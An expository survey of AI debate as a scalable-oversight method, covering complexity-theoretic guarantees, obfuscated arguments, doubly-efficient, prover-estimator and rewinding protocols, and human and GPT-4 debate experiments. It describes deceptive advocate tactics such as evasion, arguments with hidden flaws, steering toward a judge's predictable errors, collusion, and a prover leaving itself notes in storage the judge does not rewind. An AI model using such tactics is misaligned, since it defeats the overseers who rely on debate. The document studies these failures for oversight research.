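P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone. NP contains the problems where a yes answer has a proof that is easy to check, even if the proof is hard to find. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a Go match with a limited number of moves.

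Irving and colleagues prove that debate with a polynomial-time judge decides every problem in PSPACE if both advocates play optimally. A computer with limited memory can still run for an exponential number of steps, far too many for the judge to follow, but the advocates can narrow a dispute about the run by repeatedly halving it. The claimant states what the memory contained halfway through, and the challenger says which half contains an error. Each statement is short because the memory is small, and a polynomial number of halvings reduces the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check.

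Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE. They use it to argue that a weak judge need not limit what strong advocates can learn to do.

A single advocate can also convince a weak judge of any PSPACE claim by answering questions that the judge picks partly at random, a result known since about 1990. But the method requires rewriting the whole computation as algebra. Nobody can do this if some of the steps are human judgments, because an overseer can ask a person for a judgment but has no formula for it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the debate result still holds when the computation includes such steps, while the single-advocate result does not.

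Chen and colleagues give single-advocate protocols for some cases, including computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of the judgments. The disputed sum is different because one wrong entry changes the total. The opponent is most valuable when the answer depends on a single step that a random check would almost certainly miss.

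### How much the judge has to read

Polynomial time can still be far more than a person has. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many bits the judge reads. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

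Their simplest protocol concerns circuits. A circuit is a computation laid out as a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. If a circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits:

1. The claimant writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger names one gate whose stated output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, then its stated output and two inputs, which take three more, and checks that gate alone.

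If the claimant's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates would have produced the right answer. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. In the disputed sum, the claimant would similarly write out all the partial sums at once, and the challenger would point directly to a wrong one. This would take one round instead of 20, but the transcript would be very long.

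Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the method to the judge. After an ordinary debate, the claimant writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and the challenger looks for an error in it. For every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the real judge must inspect then grows only logarithmically with the question's length *n*. They also prove that the problems a judge can decide with so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each question length.

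For a question a million bits long whose answer depends on every bit, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. They give this figure as the amount needed however complex the problem, but the theorem allows a constant multiple of it. If the circuit to be checked has *n*³ gates, for example, the upper bound is 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

The measure doesn't capture human effort, because it counts a bit that takes a second to check the same as one that takes a week of thought. It also ignores the work of producing the transcript, which contains an entire computation. The protocol also requires everyone to know the circuit, so that the judge can tell what gate number 700,000 is supposed to do and where its inputs come from. A person deciding whether a contract is fair has no such diagram. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still check only a logarithmic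 number of bits when the advocates have limited computing power, when the judge's workings are opaque, or when the protocol has to consult human values.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if the honest advocate plays optimally, because the debate follows a single path and the advocate cannot go back to correct a mistake. Suppose a lying claimant confines the error to one half of the list at each split, and the challenger picks that half 99% of the time. The challenger then picks correctly at all 20 splits only 82% of the time, or 36% if its accuracy per split is 95%. An honest claimant is equally vulnerable, because one wrong half-sum gives the challenger a false claim to attack.

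Irving and colleagues acknowledge that real systems will only approximate optimal play, and that their hope that nearly optimal advocates will be nearly honest is "far from a solid argument". They also worry that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Two advocates might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then start losing to an advocate that has gone back to lying.

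The proof also gives both advocates unlimited power, which makes them equally able. Suppose instead that the claimant can add up the whole list but the challenger has time to add only 1,024 of the numbers. The claimant misstates one entry and gives the true sum of every part of the list that doesn't contain it. The challenger has to guess at each of the first ten splits, so it finds the error about once in a thousand debates.

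If the claimant had the same limit, the lie would be much harder to sustain. To confine the error to one half, the claimant has to know the true sum of the other half. Without knowing it, the claimant would usually state two false sums and lose whichever half the challenger picked.

Equal ability does not always protect the honest advocate, because the proof also assumes that this advocate can find the winning reply, not merely that one exists. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the challenger in the PSPACE protocol must work out which of the claimant's subclaims is false, and this can take much more computation than inventing them did. The difference doesn't matter if both advocates can solve any PSPACE problem, but real systems cannot. A claimant can then win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a faulty step that neither side can find.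 Researchers have designed protocols such as doubly-efficient debate for advocates with limited computing power.

At the end of the debate, the judge must check the last fact without error. If the judge misread 1% of entries at random, about 1% of final look-ups would go wrong. A predictable error is far worse because the claimant can steer the dispute towards it, which is the simplest form of judge hacking. Suppose the list contains a 1 that the judge always reads as a 7. The claimant overstates the total by 6 and, at each split, puts the extra 6 in the half that contains this entry. The challenger correctly follows the error down to the entry, the judge reads a 7, and the claimant wins, even though the judge would have read any of the other 1,048,575 entries correctly.

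Finally, both advocates need to know how the judge decides. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome depends entirely on this knowledge. A politician asks two economists whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. One side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four genuine cases, so the cases alone don't show who has more.

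Heckett and Conitzer suggest that the politician publish a random ranking of the possible submissions in advance and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked one. Although the ranking has nothing to do with wages, the side with more evidence holds the top-ranked set 99.8% of the time, because 32 cases make 35,960 different sets of four and 8 cases make only 70. If the economists didn't know the ranking, they would submit arbitrary sets, and the politician's decision would be no better than a coin toss. A human judge of AI debates cannot publish a complete rule like this, so the advocates have to infer from past verdicts how the judge decides.

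None of these assumptions limits how far the advocates can surpass the judge. The judge only has to be able to add two numbers and read an entry correctly, however powerful the advocates are. Irving and colleagues similarly conclude that once human judges are above some threshold of judging ability, only the advocates' capability limits what debate can do, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

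The ideal result does not hold if the dishonest advocate is much stronger than the honest one. A much stronger honest advocate does no harm, but since nobody knows beforehand which side is honest, a designer has to keep the two closely matched. Training a system against a copy of itself gives both sides the same general ability, but the copies could still be better at constructing arguments than at finding the flaws in them.

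### A judge who can take in only a few facts

Debate can also fail between perfect advocates if the judge cannot absorb enough of what they know. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a model called feature debate. In the model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both advocates see every feature, and each gives an answer. They then take turns to reveal *N* features each, making only verifiable statements about them, and the judge forms a belief from what they have shown. An advocate scores well if its answer is close to the judge's final belief and its opponent's answer is far from it.

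Suppose the question is whether a bridge passed all its inspections. The judge initially thinks the bridge is equally likely to have passed or failed each one, and each advocate can reveal five facts (*N* = 5). If there were five inspections and the bridge passed them all, the honest advocate can make the judge certain by revealing the five results. Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth always wins when the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either advocate can reveal all of them without help.

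Now suppose the bridge passed all eight inspections. The honest advocate reveals five passes, while its opponent uses its turns to discuss the colour of the paint. Three results remain hidden, so the judge puts the probability that the bridge passed everything at one in eight. An advocate who answered "one in eight" beats one who answered that the bridge passed, even though neither misreported a fact. Kovařík and Carey show that one feature more than *N* can be enough to make the error as large as possible.

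An advocate can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damning until the honest side explains it, which may use up several turns.

The debate in the bridge example fails partly because the judge is naive. A sceptical judge would infer from the opponent's silence about failed inspections that the bridge had passed. But scepticism doesn't help with every question. Suppose there were more than ten inspections and the judge had to decide whether the number of passes was odd or even. However the advocates used their ten turns, at least one result would stay hidden, leaving the judge at 50/50.

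The splitting protocol handles the odd-or-even question easily. The claimant says whether each half of the list contains an odd or even number of passes, the challenger disputes one of these statements, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one inspection remains. The protocol works because the claimant summarises facts that the judge hasn't seen and has to stand by the summary. Advocates in feature debate can only reveal facts one at a time. Kovařík and Carey think that such high-level claims and commitments are probably critical to debate's success, and consider them an especially promising extension of their model.

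The model also suggests a way to test a debate without knowing the right answer. If the result changes a lot depending on which advocate speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

The PSPACE result concerns what a judge can certify when the advocates play perfectly. But debate is meant to be a training method, so the advocates have to learn to play perfectly from the judge's verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that theorists have largely ignored this learning problem. They also expect an AI's advantage over people to come less from raw computing power than from what it has learned about the world, which makes the omission more serious.

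In Lechner and colleagues' model, the advocates don't know the judge's rule, only a set of possible rules that includes it. In each round, the claimant proposes an answer to a question and both sides argue. The advocates then see the verdict but never the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the claimant proposes a wrong answer.

The verdicts can mislead the advocates even if the judge applies its rule perfectly. Every true answer has a supporting argument that no reply can defeat, but a false answer also wins if the challenger misses the refutation. In one example, the challenger tries only to minimise its losses in the worst case. In that case, the claimant has an irrefutable argument and the challenger loses every round whatever it does, so this goal gives it no reason to look for refutations. A quarter of the time, the claimant starts with a false answer, wins, and repeats it forever.

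Lechner and colleagues instead propose scoring the challenger by its regret, the number of rounds it lost but could have won. In the same example, this reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

Minimising worst-case regret does not always lead advocates to correct answers. In another example, opposed advocates that do this can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while advocates that cooperate to find the answer make at most one mistake. On most questions in this example, the claimant can make a true answer irrefutable only by guessing a hidden bit, which is different for each question. No strategy can guarantee losing fewer than half of those debates, so a claimant that gives the wrong answer half the time on an easier question is still optimal by the worst-case measure.

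Each wrong verdict can also lead to many mistakes. Suppose cooperating advocates would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. A learner that sees the answers directly, with *k* of them wrong, can keep its mistakes to roughly *k* plus a smaller term. With *d* = 20 and *k* = 50, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 mistakes, compared with about 1,000 for the advocates.

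These examples are worst cases, and real judges and advocates may be much easier to train. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training advocates to cooperate could be a promising alternative. In their model, though, cooperating advocates both aim to find the right answer, and an overseer cannot assume that they do. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both advocates when both were honest, but the judge has no independent definition of honesty. Two advocates rewarded this way could collude by telling lies that agree with each other.

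## Arguments too long for the honest advocate to check

In the disputed sum, a challenger who can add up the whole list always knows which half contains the lie. But in other arguments, an advocate may be certain that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. The liar doesn't need to know where it is, and may not. Deceit then takes less computation than honesty, the reverse of what Irving and colleagues hoped. Researchers encountered this problem early, in debates with human advocates.

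### Debates about physics puzzles

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one. The debaters were more skilled than the judge but had no extra information, because the judge could read the whole problem. The team had also tried questions about texts that the judge could see only in short quotations, but it preferred problems that depended on concepts the judge found unfamiliar and confusing.

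The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the meltwater weighs the same as the ice, but a skilled liar can make the bubble seem important.

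At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. Barnes and colleagues stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and instead aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They reasoned that if honesty has a systematic advantage, it should win almost every time.

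The liars' main tactic was evasion. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand, then changed the subject with a new question. Other liars broke the problem down into statements that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking such an argument tended to do worse than those who presented their own case.

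To stop the evasions, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and then object to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and as a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

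The rounds exposed a second problem. A debater had only 250 characters for each round's argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept. In the ice-cube puzzle, a liar might say that "the ice displaces less water because of the bubble". When challenged, the liar could take "the ice" to mean either the frozen water alone or the whole cube with its bubble, whichever helped their case.

### Cross-examination

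Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. In the ice-cube example it would work like this:

1. The liar makes the ambiguous claim, and the organisers save a copy of the liar as it was at that moment.
2. The honest debater objects, and the debate moves on to the objection.
3. When the liar adopts a convenient meaning, the honest debater asks the saved copy what "the ice" meant.
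4. The copy answers without knowing which objection it has to escape.
5. The honest debater quotes the answer to the judge.

If the liar settled every detail in advance, the honest debater can attack the one that is wrong, because the liar is now committed to it. Otherwise, the liar will contradict the copy. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time.

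To question a copy of a language model that has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, the organisers only have to run the model again without the later messages. They cannot copy a person, so one version of the game used teams of two, and a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

Cross-examination extends idealised debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, but this result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination seemed to help against ambiguity. But it exposes liars only if their answers change, so a liar who answers every question consistently can still win with an argument that is too long for anyone to check.

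### One false step in a thousand

Under the team's rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. A liar could therefore win with a very large, slightly flawed argument, even when the honest debater knew it had a flaw somewhere. The team came to believe that it could build such an obfuscated argument for every physics puzzle it was studying. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the tactic emerged naturally in these debates, and suspect that other debates will tend towards it too.

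Suppose a liar's argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither advocate knows which. To them, each step seems 99.9% likely to be sound. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Repeatedly halving the disputed part of the argument works no better, because the challenger has to guess each time which half contains the flaw.

The challenger can truthfully tell the judge that one of the steps is wrong. But when an honest claimant presents a sound argument of 1,000 steps, a lying challenger can make exactly the same complaint. The judge then has to find out which kind of argument this is by checking steps. If the judge starts at 50/50 and every step checked turns out to be sound, the judge learns very little until most of the argument has been read:

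| Steps checked | Chance that the checks would have hit the one false step | Judge's probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90% | 90.9% |

Asking the advocates how confident they are in each step doesn't settle whether the whole argument is sound either. Suppose both honestly say 99.9% for every step of a 1,000-step argument. If errors occur independently, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 37%. If exactly one step is always false, it is zero, and if the steps are either all true or all false, it is 99.9%. The honest challenger may know which case applies from a simpler argument or from long experience with similar problems. But the challenger still won't know from this where the mistake is, and the judge may be unable to follow the challenger's reasons.

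In formal logic, a liar can build such an argument mechanically. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a proposition A that nobody can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first statement is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Defending each statement in a similar way turns two claims into four, and after ten levels there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Steps like these would look odd to a judge, but the team thought its flawed physics arguments were hard to tell from honest ones.

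Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the difference in computation is explicit. Someone multiplies two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the product is not prime, so both advocates know that it has factors. The liar denies this, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. The liar only has to list the intervals, but the challenger would have to factor the number to name one that contains a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time.

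The example relies on factoring being hard. In October 2026, AI systems refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. The example still holds, because the best factoring methods were already faster than exponential and the refutation does not provide a polynomial-time method.

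### Doubly-efficient debate

A designer can protect the honest advocate by ruling out arguments that it could not check in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed protocols that limit the work of both the honest advocate and the judge. If answering a question takes *T* steps, some of which are human judgments, the honest advocate needs about *T* log *T* time. The judge consults people about a fixed number of steps, however large *T* is. The honest advocate wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

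In the simplest version, every question put to a person has one fixed answer, and the debate follows the circuit protocol with human judgments as some of the gates. The claimant writes out every step, the challenger names a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. If the step calls for a human judgment, the judge asks a person. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, an honest challenger finds it by checking each step once. A more powerful liar can choose where to put the false step, but it cannot stop the challenger from reaching it. In the factoring example, the liar could never present its argument, because writing out a check of every possible factor would take far too long.

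This method works only if a complete argument for the true answer exists and a patient person could check every step. The argument's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, which excludes many of the PSPACE problems that unlimited advocates could settle. The honest claimant also has to write out the whole argument, although the judge reads almost none of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later paper gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance.

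An AI system may reach some conclusions without having an argument that a person could check line by line. For example, it may recommend a treatment because of patterns in millions of medical records. The 2023 paper leaves open whether any protocol can cover such conclusions while keeping the honest side's work manageable.

People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a second version that treats each human judgment as a probability. They imagine a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. One of its steps is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study:

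1. The claimant states how likely a person is to say that the study has a clear flaw, say 75%.
2. Each advocate picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is 0.75 or less, the study counts as flawed.
3. The challenger accepts the 75% or stops the debate.
4. If the challenger stops the debate, the judge puts the question to many people, and the claimant wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

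If the challenger never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the answer. The random draw is fair as long as one advocate picks its number at random, and cross-examination keeps each advocate from seeing the other's number first.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the risk with a number *K*. If *K* = 1, misstating every probability by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most about one point. The number of people the judge must ask grows with *K*², not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published proof, the judge must ask about 20 million people even when *K* = 1, so the theorem describes how this number grows but can't be used to choose the size of a real panel.

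When every step has to be right, *K* can be as large as the number of steps. The protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of that number. The protocol also assumes that the advocates can predict human judgments very accurately. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens if people are reliably wrong about some of the questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the economy of following a single branch of an argument, but does not ask the honest side to find a flaw that nobody can find. The challenger becomes an estimator, who only has to say how doubtful each part of the argument is. The claimant, now called the prover, has to show that the doubts are misplaced. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, the debate runs like this:

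1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into parts.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false parts is.
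4. A second random draw picks one combination. If the claim would hold in that case, the outcome is 1, and otherwise 0. The prover gains the difference between the outcome and the estimator's earlier probability if it named the right direction, and loses the difference if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover picks one part to examine, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part as the claim.
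6. When a part is small enough for a person to judge, the human verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each comparison has more weight than the one before by a factor ρ, which the designer sets in advance, and the final human check has a weight of 1. An estimator that misleads early and is caught at the end therefore loses more than it gained.

Suppose ρ = 4 and the liar presents the flawed 1,000-step argument in a single split. The estimator defeats the liar without finding the flaw. It gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a 99.9% probability of being correct, since exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be that one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover earns nothing by comparing them. The prover must then pick a step and bet that 99.9% is too low or too high, which also earns nothing on average because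 99.9% is correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given prover, some estimator can do this on average over the questions, using computation comparable to the prover's. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the bound is reasonable only if each split has few parts. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one.

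### When a true argument is too fragile

Suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same estimates as before. The honest prover again finds nothing inconsistent. It picks a step and says that the 99.9% estimate is too low, a person confirms the step, and the prover earns 0.001. If the estimator had accepted the conclusion, the prover would have earned the initial reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. The estimator therefore does better by lying, and the prover earns almost as little as it would for a false argument.

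Some arguments can contain more errors and still hold. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support a drug and the claim is that most do. The claim fails only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. To deny the claim consistently, the estimator has to give the supporting studies an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. The prover picks one of these studies, a person confirms it, and the prover earns at least 0.25. That is more than 0.0625, so this time the estimator does better by telling the truth.

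Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the difference as a stability condition. A true argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being misjudged. The drug argument is stable with ρ = 4 however many studies there are, while an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps is stable only with ρ = 1,000. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which left an error in its main theorem. The 2026 revision corrected the error.

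If no stable argument exists, the honest prover may lose, so the protocol rejects some true answers. A dishonest prover still cannot expect to win by defending a false one. Developers could notice the lack of stable arguments during training, because the prover's average reward would stay below what an honest prover with a stable argument can guarantee itself.

Setting ρ higher would admit more fragile arguments but make training very slow. With *d* levels of splitting, developers need roughly ρ^*d* debates to get a useful training signal. For five levels of ten parts each, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ = 4, compared with 100,000 if the challenger picked parts at random. For a chain of 1,024 necessary steps that the prover keeps halving, ρ = 2 with ten levels. That again means about 1,000 debates, so the protocol has no advantage over checking steps at random.

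How much this matters depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability in empirical science and in legal reasoning, where a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They don't expect it in mathematical proofs, so they suggest that advocates could support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

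Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the protocol, that it does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments, Barnes argued that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, because the protocol does not solve the examples from the physics debates. The difficulty is recognising sound arguments, since an overseer could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

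Prover-estimator debate also requires the two advocates to be closely matched. Irving wrote in the same discussion that the estimator needs to know what the prover knows. A stronger or very different prover could steer the argument in ways the estimator could not defend against. Doubly-efficient debate tolerates a far stronger liar because the honest side checks the whole argument, work that prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid.

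### Rewinding a single prover

Debate needs at least one advocate that argues for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do without this by using a power that overseers have over AI systems but not over human witnesses. The judge can save the prover's state and restore it later, and the prover then has no memory of what happened in between. In outline, their protocol works as follows:

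1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every step, including what it claims people would say wherever the computation calls for a human judgment. It stores the record in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places.
2. The judge saves the prover's state and asks for one small piece of the record.
3. The judge restores the saved state and asks for another piece, repeating this as often as necessary. The prover cannot adapt an answer to the other questions, because it never remembers them.
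4. From these pieces, the judge checks that the recorded judgments really lead to the claimed answer.
5. The judge picks some of the recorded human judgments at random and asks people whether they are right.

The guarantee covers only robust computations, whose answer stays the same even if up to a fraction *ε* of the human judgments are wrong. A prover that claims a false answer must therefore have falsified more than that fraction. If *ε* is 10%, 44 random checks miss every false judgment less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues had already given single-advocate protocols for robust computations. Rewinding greatly reduces the judge's work, but it does not help with an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps.

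Cross-examination also relies on the fact that an AI system restored to an earlier state cannot fit its answers to later events. In cross-examination, an opponent asks the questions, usually to establish what a claim meant, and must know which claim to ask about. Rewinding lets the judge ask the questions without an opponent, but it requires the computation to be robust, which cross-examination does not. Guan and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if the prover can write to storage that the judge does not also rewind. A debater that could leave itself notes in such storage could defeat cross-examination in the same way.

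The rewinding protocol uses no cryptography, unlike one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, and its guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues, writing while the October results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis were still under review, cite them as a reason to avoid unproven assumptions about what is hard to compute. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which works only if those results hold. Refuting the hypothesis does not by itself break cryptography that relies only on attacks taking more than polynomial time. The guarantees for doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate do not rest on any such assumption.

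Guan and colleagues measured how much work the judge and the prover did in a test on pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier that sees only six pixels of a picture replaced the human judgments. The computation showed the classifier up to 67 million random selections of pixels from one picture and took a majority vote on whether the picture showed a given digit. In the largest case, the judge consulted the classifier only about 80 times, while the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The researchers chose pictures on which the vote was not close. They acknowledge that, for a simple majority vote, the judge could have estimated the result without a prover by checking about as many selections.

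## Experiments where the advocates have information the judge lacks

The guarantees for debate assume that advocates play well enough to find the winning reply. To test how real advocates perform, researchers mostly followed the 2018 proposal and hid information from the judge. If the judge then does better with the advocates than without them, the advocates must have passed on some of it.

### Six pixels of a digit

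Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2018, using pictures of handwritten digits. Both advocates saw the whole picture. The honest one named the true digit and the liar named a different one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge, a small neural network, had seen six. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. An advocate could choose misleading pixels but could not change their values.

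Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on random pixels. It recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but when the advocates chose the pixels, the advocate for the true digit won on 88.9% of pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. Without that commitment, the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, and could switch digits to suit the pixels already shown. The honest advocate then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

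The most successful lies passed off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the advocates could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest advocate defending a 5 could not show the judge the empty space where an 8 would have a stroke. Quotations from a story likewise cannot show the judge what the story leaves out.

Before every move, each advocate used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge itself to evaluate them, so neither advocate had to learn how to persuade it. Both therefore had an almost perfect model of the judge, and the honest advocate still had the advantage. But the advocates could not make statements about the pixels, so the experiment did not test whether statements could mislead the judge.

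Irving and colleagues also built a website on which two people argue about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. If an advocate falsely says a spot is green, the opponent can reveal that spot and win, so an opponent who doesn't do this has in effect accepted the claim. In informal games, the team found it extremely difficult to lie, but they did not run a formal test.

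### Written arguments that did not help

The next experiments used language, and most drew on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Arguments could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

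The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to answer each question and could always search the story during that time. On some questions they also saw both sides' quotations, and on others they saw the quotations and the arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and readers with unlimited time. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations added, but adding the arguments as well didn't help (71.7%). In a survey of 91 of the workers, nearly a quarter said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them.

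The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading ones. Parrish and colleagues therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose the 16 best of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals too. These differences were not statistically significant. Poor writing doesn't explain the result, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for the right answers higher.

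This was a demanding test. The judges could look things up and already had the best quotations from both sides, so an argument had to add something to that evidence. They also couldn't question the writers.

### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues changed both of these conditions in 2023 by letting judges question the advocates and never showing the judges the whole story. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, but the judges were always people.

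With human advocates, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Because some of the questions were flawed, they estimate that even someone who had read the story would be right only about 92.5% of the time. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% rather than 5.8%.

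These results don't contradict those of Parrish and colleagues. Without any arguments, judges who can search the story are right about 70% of the time, while judges who can't see it are right close to 50% of the time. Michael and colleagues also compared debate with a lone advocate, not with a selection of quotations. They showed that an opponent helps a judge who relies on advocates for all information about the story, but they didn't show that arguments help the judge more than the evidence they contain.

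When GPT-4 was the advocate, adding an opponent made no detectable difference to accuracy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used less than half as much new quotation per round as the human advocates, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer, which they accepted 74% of the time. They could confidently reject its answer after catching it in a clumsy lie, but they still had some doubt when it was honest. A lone advocate that lies this badly does little harm, so an opponent has little to correct.

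The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. They averaged −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, which is worse than the −1 a judge would get by answering 50/50 without listening at all. The scores were low partly because of the penalty for extra rounds and partly because the judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

The mistakes in debates also differed from those in consultancies. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest advocate. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest advocate had missed evidence they could have used. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled advocates to make the first problem worse and the second better. But the dishonest debaters may also have missed winning strategies, which is harder to detect because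 the researchers would have to think of those strategies themselves.

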